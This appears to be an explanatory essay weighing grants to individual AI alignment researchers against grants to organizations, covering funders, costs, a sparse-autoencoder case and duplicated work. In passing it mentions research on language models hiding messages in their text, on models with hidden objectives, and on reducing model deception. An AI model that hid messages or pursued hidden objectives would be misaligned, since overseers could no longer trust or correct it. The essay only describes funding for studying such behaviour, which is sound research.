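# Should funders back individual alignment researchers or alignment organizations?

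## What it means to fund a person instead of an organization

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it somewhat more broadly, to include making AI that avoids harmful side effects and that people can still oversee and control. The work is difficult partly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

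Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay for much of alignment research. Most other funding comes from philanthropists, and some comes from governments. A donor can give to an organization that employs researchers or pay a researcher directly. Donors disagree about which does more good, partly because they define "individual" differently.

### How an independent researcher gets paid

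An independent researcher does research on a grant, without a job at a company, university or nonprofit, and is in practice self-employed. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older guide on the web forum LessWrong, a 29-year-old researcher described earning about $90,000 a year, choosing their own research agenda (the questions and methods someone pursues over several projects), spending roughly a day on each grant application, and getting a decision about a month later.

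The application can be very short. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 based on a form that takes about 15 minutes, and it replies in five days on average. It also offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. That form takes 45 minutes, and BlueDot replies in 12 days on average. These figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders. Manifund also runs a website where people post proposals publicly for donors to fund.

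Other funders take longer. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, evaluated applications to one of its programs once a quarter. At least three technical advisors reviewed each application, and the institute interviewed promising applicants and aimed to decide within eight weeks. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and only the strong ones went on to write a full proposal.

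A successful applicant receives a stipend for living expenses and sometimes a separate sum for computing. An older OpenAI fellowship for graduate students provided $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The duties can be light. OpenAI, for example, asked its grantees for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. When the stipend runs out, the researcher has to apply again, to the same funder or another, and the results of the last grant become part of the case for a new one.

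American tax law complicates paying individuals. Private foundations often need the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to approve a program of grants to individuals in advance, according to *Grants to Individuals Investing in People and Their Communities* from Candid, a publisher of guidance for grantmakers. A foundation can instead send the money through a university or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for someone without charitable status, usually for a percentage fee. It can also give the money to another organization that makes the grants. The IRS treats this last option as a grant to an organization and exempts it from advance approval, but Candid's *Mechanism for Funding Grants-to-Individuals* notes that the foundation loses the exemption if it keeps authority over any aspect of the program. The tax treatment therefore depends on who makes the decisions,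 and so does the most useful definition of funding a person.

### Who decides how to use the money

Funding a person leaves the final decision about the money to the recipient, perhaps within some limits, while funding an organization gives that decision to a director or board above the researchers. The two also call for different scrutiny, since a funder who backs a person mainly judges that person's ability, character and past work, and treats their current project or employer as further evidence about them.

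Hardly any researchers work alone, and they have collaborators and projects whether or not they have an employer, so it isn't obvious what a donor chooses by funding an individual. One way to draw the distinction is to suppose that the researcher loses faith in the project in the third month. The donor funded a person if she can start on a different question with different people without asking anyone, and an organization if a manager has to agree.

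Whether a grant funds a person doesn't depend on whether that person has an employer. A professor who controls her own grant has an employer but still decides how to spend the money, while an independent researcher funded for a tightly specified project has no employer but little discretion. Founders are harder to classify. Manifund reports that the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs people rather than set projects, but its grants can pay for anything from a first piece of research to several years of building an organization. A founder who uses such a grant to hire researchers becomes their manager, and the grant to a person becomes a grant to an organization, though the recipient is the same.

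### From a lone researcher to a large nonprofit

The options form a range, and a donor can enter it at any point:

- **A lone researcher** on a stipend, like the author of the LessWrong guide.
- **An informal pair**, two people with separate grants who work together and have no legal entity.
- **A team of three or four.** The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) payout report includes $200,000 for three people to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. (This wasn't alignment research, but the form of the grant is typical of what a small team might receive.) The Long-Term Future Fund, or LTFF, made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026.
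- **A fellowship.** The same report has $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week program that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors. The donor pays the program, and the program picks the people.
- **A university group**, where a professor usually has wide freedom and the students and staff have less.
- **A large nonprofit.** Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder.

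Recipients also move along the range. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus, an alignment research group, got started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors, people to whom Manifund gives a budget to grant at their own discretion. Timaeus grew, then merged with another organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than a thousand times the original sum. Manifund chose this case as a success story while raising money for its next round of regranting, so it shows that such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it happens.

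Much of the argument between the two camps is about very small organizations, which fall in the middle of the range. Some people who defend funding individuals credit most of the best alignment work to independent researchers and very small organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center when each had three or four people. Someone who thinks researchers do better with an employer can cite the same two groups, since both were nonprofits with staff. If the distinction depends on who decides what to work on, four people who set their agenda together are close to the individual end, whatever their legal status. But not everyone defines it that way, so it helps to ask where a speaker would put a four-person nonprofit before comparing "individuals" with "organizations".

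### How much money there is, and whom it can reach

The figures in the following table come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, except the averages, which are calculated by dividing those figures. The bulletin describes many of the figures as best guesses. The same dollar can appear twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average | Expected to give in 2026 | General applications |
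|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025; money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) | $409M | 232 | $1.76M | $1B | no |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | 0 | – | $250M | no |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | – | – | $200M | no |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | – | – | $100M | no |
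| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | – | – | – | $100M | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (money from Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026) | $35M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M | yes |
| Lightcone Commons (part-time evaluators advise several donors; new in 2026) | $0 | 0 | – | $45M | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (time-sensitive gaps) | about $15M | – | – | $40M | no |
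| Schmidt Sciences (mainly academic research) | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M | no |
| BlueDot Impact (small grants to people and new projects) | about $0 | about 0 | – | $11M | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | – | – | – | about $10M | yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8M | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the LTFF, which made the 2025 grants) | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M | yes |

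The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but those figures are less certain. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants, including the one to Resolution. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, so the growth mostly reflects existing donors giving more.

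Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.76 million, while Manifund's average project received about $41,000. At the income in the LessWrong guide, the Manifund figure would support one researcher for five or six months, and the Coefficient figure would support the same researcher for nearly twenty years. Nobody gives one person a grant that large, so most of Coefficient's money must go to groups. Coefficient would have needed about 10,000 grants of Manifund's size to give away the same total in 2025, and even a small grant takes staff time to assess.

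The gap between the two funders remains despite the wide range of grant sizes and whether the average is taken per grant or per project. Coefficient's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, and Manifund's go up to $500,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, which is about $15,000 per grant or $25,000 per project.

The last column of the table matters at least as much to someone working alone. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8% of the total. Less than that is open to individuals, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the largest share, recommended 115 grants to 114 organizations in its main 2026 round. A researcher without an invitation can also apply to one of Coefficient's open calls, but the smallest grants in these calls are mostly sized for a team. Its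 AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, which had a January 2026 deadline, was open to both individuals and organizations and typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

Some of the large donors' money reaches individuals through organizations. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 as general support over three years. In September 2026 it also transferred its program for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a further grant to support it. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. The 1,181 smallest averaged about $3,000, which might cover a trip or some computing. The other 95, for people moving into the field, averaged about $59,000. Because a grant to an organization can become many grants to people, it is hard to say what share of the field's money goes to individuals, and Manifund's bulletin has no estimate.

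The table leaves out government funders. AISI's Alignment Project, which also has private backers, has £27 million and a first group of 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 per project. Its support can include computing and expert advice as well as cash. AISI decides each package case by case, based partly on whether the applicant is an academic team, a start-up or an independent researcher.

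### The arguments on each side

For funding people:

- A researcher with no one above her can pursue an idea that no organization would put on its agenda.
- Many people who think differently make a more varied set of bets than a few organizations whose staff share a view.
- More of each dollar pays for research, and less for overhead (management, offices, accounting and fundraising).
- A funder who knows the field can judge one person more easily than a whole organization.

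For funding organizations:

- Colleagues and managers notice when someone is stuck or wrong, and a person working alone may not find out for months.
- If a researcher leaves, an organization can hire another and carry on with the project.
- Some research needs more engineers, computing and administration than one person can put together.
- A donor with only a few hours to spare can find and check an established organization more easily than an unknown individual.
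- Some safety problems have no one responsible for them and need an institution to take them on, which is the reason Coefficient Giving gives for Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders.

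## Room for unconventional research, and the risk of duplicated work

A common reason for paying individuals is that nobody knows how to solve alignment yet, so somebody should be free to try ideas that no organization would hire them to try. John Wentworth, who wrote the LessWrong guide to independent research, sets out this argument in some detail. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes alignment as preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers don't yet agree on the field's problems, methods or standards of success. (The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science.) The argument goes roughly like this:

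1. People in alignment disagree about the questions as well as the answers, partly because the AI systems they worry about most don't exist yet.
2. The current ways of framing the problem probably aren't good enough, so someone has to invent better ones.
3. Organizations hire people to work on agendas that they already have, and those agendas come from the current framings.
4. New framings will therefore tend to come from people who aren't committed to any organization's agenda, and grants are one of the few ways for such people to make a living.

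Wentworth is a fair example of what he recommends. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he discusses agency in bacteria and in financial markets, and the hypothesis that very different minds will end up using many of the same concepts. An alignment organization seems unlikely to have advertised a job combining these topics in 2019.

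This freedom has a drawback, which Wentworth illustrates with Kuhn's account of optics before Newton. Each writer on light felt forced to "build his field anew from its foundations". With no standard set of experiments, he could choose whichever he liked, but he then spent much of his book arguing with rival schools. An independent alignment researcher has the same problem. She has to explain why her question matters, why her tools might work and what success would look like, often starting from intuitions that she can't formalize, and much of this has to happen before anyone will pay her. The grant application takes only a day because months of public writing may come before it. Funders also find it much harder to compare twenty researchers who each use their own vocabulary than twenty who compete on one benchmark.

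AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 120 people, makes a related argument that most plausible directions in alignment remain unexplored while talent and money concentrate on a few popular agendas. It therefore tries many neglected ideas, each with a small chance of mattering, and drops the bad ones quickly. It pays for this partly out of its consulting profits. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside summary, puts the effort at about 15 full-time staff. In one project, self-other overlap, AE Studio tries to make a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike, hoping this will make the model less deceptive. The idea comes from the neuroscience of empathy.

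But AE Studio is an organization, and it gives its researchers engineers, managers and computing. So its argument supports funding unusual ideas but has little bearing on whether to fund them through individuals. AE Studio also shows that an organization can make variety its agenda instead of hiring for established ones. A researcher can also use one route after the other. Carauleanu, who leads the self-other overlap work, had earlier used grants from the LTFF and the Center for AI Safety for some early work on what cognitive science could offer alignment, and AE Studio later supplied a team.

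### Is the field still preparadigmatic?

Wentworth wrote his guide several years ago, but some people still describe the field much as he did. AE Studio reports that fewer than one in ten of the leading alignment researchers it surveyed expected today's methods to solve the core problem before AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains a $7.5 million grant to AISI's Alignment Project partly by saying that nobody knows which approaches will last. The project funds work in fields as far apart as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

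This is weaker evidence than it looks. AE Studio ran the survey itself and is seeking funding for alternatives to current methods. Researchers can also share a paradigm and still doubt that it will succeed in time. Cancer researchers, for example, largely agree on what a good clinical trial looks like, but few expect current drugs to cure every cancer.

Parts of alignment have started to look like ordinary science, most clearly mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior in terms of its internal parts. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites three redesigns of a single tool, published in 2024 and 2025, a study of one of the tool's typical failures, and a paper claiming that a rival tool works better. A newcomer to this field can find a well-defined problem without first having to invent terms to describe it.

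So the argument has probably become weaker for interpretability, but it remains stronger for questions like how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. Donors who find it persuasive should apply it topic by topic. They should also be careful about treating agreement as progress. Researchers may adopt the same method because it comes with tutorials, mentors and jobs. Then the topic will look settled even though it still needs people who question it.

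### What research needs a frontier model?

Freedom to choose a research question isn't worth much if studying it requires a model that only a few companies have. OpenAI says that companies like itself are in a unique position to do research that depends on frontier models (the most capable ones) and a lot of computing, and that outsiders often find such work difficult. It sees more of a role for outsiders in conceptual, theoretical and exploratory research. This division is plausible, though it's also convenient for OpenAI because it leaves the study of the company's models largely to its own staff.

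There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how much alignment research needs this kind of access. Checking the safeguards on a new model clearly needs it, and proving a theorem about idealized agents clearly doesn't. A lot of work falls in between, because researchers can do it on small open models but can't be sure the results will hold for larger ones.

Experiments of this kind can be very cheap. The LTFF's report on 11 months of grants, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for renting computer chips. He published a benchmark and found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically follow them on hard ones, even when they seem to have the necessary knowledge. The LTFF also paid $2,000 for computing to study how language models might come to hide messages in their text. Those prices are from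 2023 and 2024, for the models of that time. Some work has since become easier for outsiders because researchers have released ready-made interpretability tools for open models such as Google's Gemma 2.

How much the lack of access matters depends partly on timelines. Theory is the easiest work to do without a company's permission, but it tends to take the longest to produce useful results. Someone who expects extremely capable AI within two or three years will therefore give it much less weight and see fewer useful things for an independent researcher to do. The opposite conclusion could be reasonable for someone who expects today's methods to fail and has ten years in mind.

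### Do independent researchers choose unusual topics?

The LTFF's grants offer a partial test. The fund made 141 grants in the period that the report covers, worth $5.4 million. Zhang and colleagues give a short purpose for most of them, usually in the applicant's own words. Some are certainly unusual:

- $200,000 for a year of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions
- $90,000 for experiments on whether collective human intelligence could speed up alignment research
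- $50,000 toward a PhD on extensions of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent
- $36,000 to design a "longtermist industrial conglomerate" based on a reputation economy

But at least two dozen of the grants went to interpretability, far more than to any other technical topic. Three of these mention Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, as the grantee's supervisor or as the author of a list of open problems the grantee planned to work from. Even an open-ended grant could lead to interpretability work. Bart Bussmann received $9,057 to spend two months testing whether he was suited to alignment research and choosing a direction. By 2025 he had co-written at least three papers on sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool that has been redesigned so many times. This looks like a very good use of the money, but it didn't give the field a new direction.

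The list shows what the LTFF chose to fund, which may differ from what people wanted to do, and many of the grantees were students or people changing careers who had good reasons to start with an established topic. Still, the list is much less varied than it would be if each grantee had brought their own framing. The fund noticed this too, and by the time of the report it had raised its bar for interpretability grants, both because other funders and employers had become interested and because it hoped to encourage work on other agendas.

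Wentworth's guide quotes another researcher, Adam Shimi, who observed that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the most obvious one. Wentworth thinks the remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his case was systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An applicant who knows some programming and machine learning and reads the same blogs as everyone else may well find that someone has already had her idea. If he's right, a donor looking for originality should pay more attention to what an applicant knows than to whether she has an employer.

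### Small teams and disruptive work

People who think small groups are more original often cite research on the size of scientific teams. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and a later version, published in *Nature* in 2019, covered 65 million. The researchers found that small teams were more likely to introduce new directions and drew on older, less popular work, while large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas.

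Their measure of disruption uses citations. Suppose that, among later papers, $a$ cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list, $b$ cite both, and $c$ cite works in the reference list but not the paper itself. The score is

$$D = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

A score near 1 means later researchers cite the paper and stop citing the work it built on. A negative score means they mostly cite it together with its sources, as expected if the paper developed existing work.

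*Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarizes the *Nature* version and puts the small teams at three people or fewer. As an explanation, it suggests that solo authors and small teams have less to lose, whereas a large group avoids risk because it needs a constant supply of money. It also describes small and large teams as complementary, since small teams' discoveries often become the topics that large teams develop. Wu, Wang and Evans likewise concluded that both deserve support.

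The finding is now in dispute. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) argues that for scientific papers the advantage of small teams is largely an artifact of measurement. It also notes that large teams have produced many recognized breakthroughs in recent decades. The formula could create a measurement artifact when a paper has a short reference list or a database has recorded only part of it. Few later papers can then cite anything on that list, so $b$ and $c$ shrink and the score rises even if the paper wasn't disruptive. Because this criticism is so new and doesn't cover patents or software, it would be premature to reject the original result, but donors shouldn't put much weight on it either.

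Even if the result holds, it doesn't tell us much about people working alone on grants. The data record team size, not employment, so three colleagues at a large university count as a small team. People who choose to work in small teams may also differ from those who don't, in which case paying someone to work alone wouldn't make her more disruptive. The data include only finished work, so they miss anyone who worked alone for a year and produced nothing, which is one of the main risks for a donor. And much conceptual work in alignment appears in blog posts, which citation databases tend to miss.

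### How much does duplication cost?

More researchers don't necessarily bring more ideas, and a simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that each research direction has a 10% chance of being viable, and that each researcher has a 30% chance of success on a viable direction and no chance on any other. A donor can afford twenty researchers and needs only one to succeed.

If all twenty choose different directions, each has a 3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. If they instead cluster on five directions, four to each, each direction succeeds with probability $0.1 \times (1 - 0.7^4)$, or 7.6%, and the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.924^5$, or about 33%.

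| How the twenty researchers spread out | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Twenty directions, one person on each | 46% |
| Ten directions, two people on each | 41% |
| Five directions, four people on each | 33% |
| One direction, all twenty people | 10% |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Adding people to a good direction protects against one researcher failing at it, but doesn't help if the direction is bad, so variety is worth a lot when bad directions are the main risk. Variety can help even when the unusual directions are less promising than the popular ones. With these numbers, spreading researchers out is better as long as the fifteen additional directions are each more than about 5.4% likely to be viable, compared with 10% for the original five.

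If twenty people each pick at random from twenty directions, without talking to each other, they will cover only about thirteen. This gives about a 41% chance of success, so they keep most of the benefit of variety even without coordinating. The larger danger is that everyone reads the same material and makes the same choice.

Duplicated work still has some value, however. A second person on a direction adds about 70% as much to its chance of success as she would add to a new one, though a fourth adds only about a third as much. Repeated failures are also more informative than a single failure. After one person fails, the chance that the direction is viable falls from 10% to about 7%, which is little reason to abandon it. After four people fail, it falls below 3%. The calculation also assumes that everybody recognizes a success. In practice the first positive result might be a mistake, and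 a second group that gets the same result by a different route can be worth more than a new idea.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

The best-known overlap between independent alignment researchers and a company involved sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard for interpretability researchers to understand the model by looking at its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

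A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those concepts. It takes the activations of a group of neurons, $x$, and approximates them as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The term $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so the network learns to represent each input with only a few of them. If it works, one feature might respond to Korean text and very little else.

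Both groups were following up Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), which suggested three ways to find features hidden by superposition. One was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the approach later that year. In September 2023, Sharkey, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders came out on 4 October.

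In the first group, Smith had support from the LTFF, Huben from Open Philanthropy, and Cunningham from the MATS mentoring program. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the computing through EleutherAI, an open research group, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models. The LTFF had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues describe one of these stipends as money to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, a different project. Smith could apparently move to a more promising idea without losing his funding, which is what people who favor funding individuals hope for. In October 2023 the LTFF awarded Smith, Cunningham and Ewart about $84,000 between them for this and related work.

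The papers overlapped but weren't interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open models with several layers, so anyone could check the results on the same models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but in much more depth. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points, tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one set of 4,096 features closely. They published interactive displays of the features and advice on training. They also reported a useful negative result, that forcing a model's neurons to be sparse from the start didn't make them interpretable.

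People disagree about how valuable the first group's work was. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up the grant for the LTFF, thought both groups' research on sparse autoencoders was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though he said he wasn't an expert. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it provided enough evidence for others to build on, while the independent work hadn't settled the matter. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

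Both could be right, since a less conclusive paper can still add to the evidence. The independent paper also had some influence. According to the references in *SplInterp* (2025), it appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and Cunningham co-authored Anthropic's follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Researchers still cite the two 2023 papers together, as in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026).

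The two papers were not independent discoveries, however. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, had given feedback on earlier versions of the other one. The independent researchers were also developing an approach that a company had suggested in public, so the case provides little support for the claim that organizations ignore new framings. It better supports the more modest claim that people on small grants can make rapid progress on a promising idea while it's still unclear whether it will work.

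The overlap also did not protect anyone against the method itself proving disappointing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Sharkey, Bussmann and others. If the doubters turn out to be right, both groups will have been unlucky together, like the four people in the calculation who all work on one bad direction.

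### Does unpublished company research make overlap unavoidable?

Independent researchers can only avoid repeating work that they know about, and companies publish some work late or not at all. For example, Anthropic's researchers began their work on dictionary learning with a network that reads handwritten digits, an easier problem than language models. They described those experiments on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their interpretability research site, only in January 2024, after the main paper had come out. They also spent significant time on failed attempts to build sparse models, and someone outside the company who had the same idea in early 2023 could easily have spent six months on it.

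Unpublished failures are probably a bigger problem than unpublished successes, because a company has more reason to announce a success. If it never writes up what didn't work, each new group of outsiders may try it again. Outsiders also can't tell whether a direction looks neglected because nobody has thought of it or because companies have privately given up on it.

Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, but the amount depends on the topic and on which researchers talk to each other. The sparse autoencoder groups had at least some contact before either paper appeared. Funders can help reduce overlap, since they see many applications and can tell two people they're working on the same thing. Overlap is also less likely on topics where companies do little, such as more abstract theory, although companies may then be slower to use the results.

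A company could also show its unpublished work to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential. This would prevent some duplication, but the agreement might restrict what the outsiders could publish or say about the company. For some donors, that would defeat one purpose of funding outsiders.

### Independence from AI companies

Those donors want some technically capable people to be free to criticize AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers. Employees who think their company's safety plan is bad have to consider their salary, their colleagues and often their shares before saying so, while researchers funded by grants don't have these ties to the company.

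A grantee may want a job at an AI company later, though, since grants are short and these companies are among the obvious next employers. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the people the LTFF funded to work on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Drake Thomas and Monte MacDiarmid all received LTFF money during the 11 months the report covers, and all three co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic paper on auditing models for hidden objectives. This is good for their careers and possibly for safety at Anthropic. But if grants often lead to jobs at AI companies, some grantees will hesitate to criticize those companies.

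Money and access can have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues relied on OpenAI credits for part of their analysis. OpenAI now also contributes to the Alignment Project, although it says its grant doesn't influence how the project selects research. Funders depend on others too. The LTFF distanced itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to make itself and its grantees more independent.

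If researchers outside AI companies do speak more freely, that is a reason to fund nonprofits and universities as well as individuals. A nonprofit with a year of savings and a lawyer may be better able to risk angering a large company than someone whose stipend runs out in a few months. An individual has the advantage mainly when the nonprofit needs the company's models, money or goodwill.

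## What a year of research costs by each route

People who favor funding individuals often argue that it's cheap because it avoids most of an organization's overhead. In late 2024 the LTFF estimated that $1 million would fund about ten person-years of work, at typical stipends of around $100,000 a year.

Individual grants vary a lot around that figure. In 2022 and early 2023 the LTFF paid $6,000 for six months of study and research by someone in Buenos Aires, $96,000 for a year of alignment research by another grantee, and $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work on how AI systems acquire values in training. The estimate allows for this variation by assigning half of the $1 million to five to ten people in training and half to two to five established researchers. The established researchers would therefore cost between $100,000 and $250,000 each.

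### What organizations spend per person

Redwood Research is a useful comparison because it is small and its tax filings are public. Redwood spent $2,922,498 in 2024 and had six employees, according to Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American nonprofits. Of this, $679,955 went to Constellation, a former Redwood program that had become a separate organization. Excluding that payment, Redwood spent ($2,922,498 − $679,955) ÷ 6, or about $374,000, per employee.

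The headcount is a weak point in this calculation. Nearly all the wages went to three people, one of whom left in July, so Redwood had fewer than six full-time employees over the year. But it also paid $337,323 to contractors, who aren't in the headcount. These two errors affect the result in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

The year 2024 was also unusual for Redwood. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood spent $12.6 million in 2023, when its wage bill was more than four times its 2024 level. In 2024 it took in only $22,060 and drew on its savings. Its large grant from Coefficient Giving may have changed its cost per person since then.

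Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a cleaner figure because its budget counts part-time staff as fractions of a full-time position. Forethought studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, which is related to alignment, but it isn't a typical alignment organization. Its basic budget for 2026 is $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. With $5.1 million it would have 16.02 staff at about $318,000 each, so growing wouldn't noticeably lower the cost per person.

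Forethought includes all of its staff in these numbers. If two-thirds of them were researchers (an assumption), a researcher-year would cost about $476,000.

Resolution, the newest large organization, is probably more expensive still. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. Under its earlier name, Sequent, it aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It hasn't said how long the grant should last, but if the full amount supported an average of 50 people for four years, each person-year would cost $800,000.

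| Route | Calculation | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, typical stipend | $1M ÷ 10 | $100,000 |
| LTFF, established researcher | $500,000 ÷ 2 to 5 | $100,000–$250,000 |
| Forethought, 2026 budget | $4.1M ÷ 12.93 | $317,000 |
| Redwood, 2024 | $2.24M ÷ 6 | $374,000 |
| Resolution, assuming 50 people for four years | $160M ÷ 200 | $800,000 |

On the headline figures, a year of research at an organization costs at least three times as much as a typical stipend. But the LTFF's range goes up to $250,000 for an experienced researcher, and Forethought's average is only 27% higher.

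### What the extra money buys

The next table divides Redwood's 2024 spending into four parts, again leaving out the transfer to Constellation. It assumes that the three large computing contracts aren't also counted in the contractors' fees.

| Redwood's spending | Total | Per employee | What an independent researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll tax | $842,174 | $140,000 | Lives on the stipend and buys her own health insurance |
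| Computing and access to models | $623,121 | $104,000 | Asks for a separate sum, finds free credits or chooses work that needs little |
| Contractors | $337,323 | $56,000 | Does the work herself or adds contractors to the grant |
| Everything else, including office costs, software, dues, accounting and insurance | $439,925 | $73,000 | Works from home or rents a desk, and does her own paperwork |

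Redwood spent slightly more per employee on computing than an entire LTFF stipend. An independent researcher running the same experiments needs the same chips, and may pay more for them if she can't negotiate a discount. This part of the difference depends on the kind of research, so a donor can't avoid it by funding a person instead of an organization. Computing doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because Forethought spends over $300,000 per person even though its work is mostly conceptual.

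The cost of each route depends heavily on the researcher's pay. Redwood's two best-paid employees, its chief scientist and its chief executive, received an average of about $303,000 including benefits, three times the LTFF's typical stipend. The gap between their pay and that of a recent graduate on a six-month grant mostly reflects seniority. If either of them left Redwood and asked a funder for the same pay, most of the apparent saving from funding an individual would disappear.

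The LTFF also deliberately paid less than market rates. A common rule among its managers was to offer new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry for similar work. By that rule, someone with a $100,000 stipend gives up about $43,000 a year. The donor saves this money, but the researcher is in effect donating it. The LTFF also acknowledged that its grants came without health insurance, an office or operations support, and offered less financial security than a job.

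Some researchers will accept a low stipend in exchange for freedom, while others have children or student loans and will take a job instead. Some Long-Term Future Fund grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A funder that keeps stipends low may therefore pay less for each year of research but have fewer researchers to choose from.

Individual researchers also bear the cost of gaps between grants. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, but in mid-2023, when it was short of money, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. A researcher who earns $100,000 from each one-year grant and then goes two months without pay averages about $86,000 a year. An organization with savings can keep paying people while it looks for its next grant, as Redwood did in 2024.

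Grants to individuals can include overhead too. Zhang and colleagues describe an LTFF grant that gave Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Another grant provided $99,330 for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time workers to maintain websites for the field, including a third for software and other costs. Neither grant was for research, but an independent researcher who needs an editor or a part-time engineer has the same kinds of expenses.

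Management is the hardest cost to estimate. A researcher who works alone saves the cost of a manager, but her stipend doesn't show that she has to decide for herself when to drop a project and spends research time on accounts and applications.

### Forty small grants or one large one

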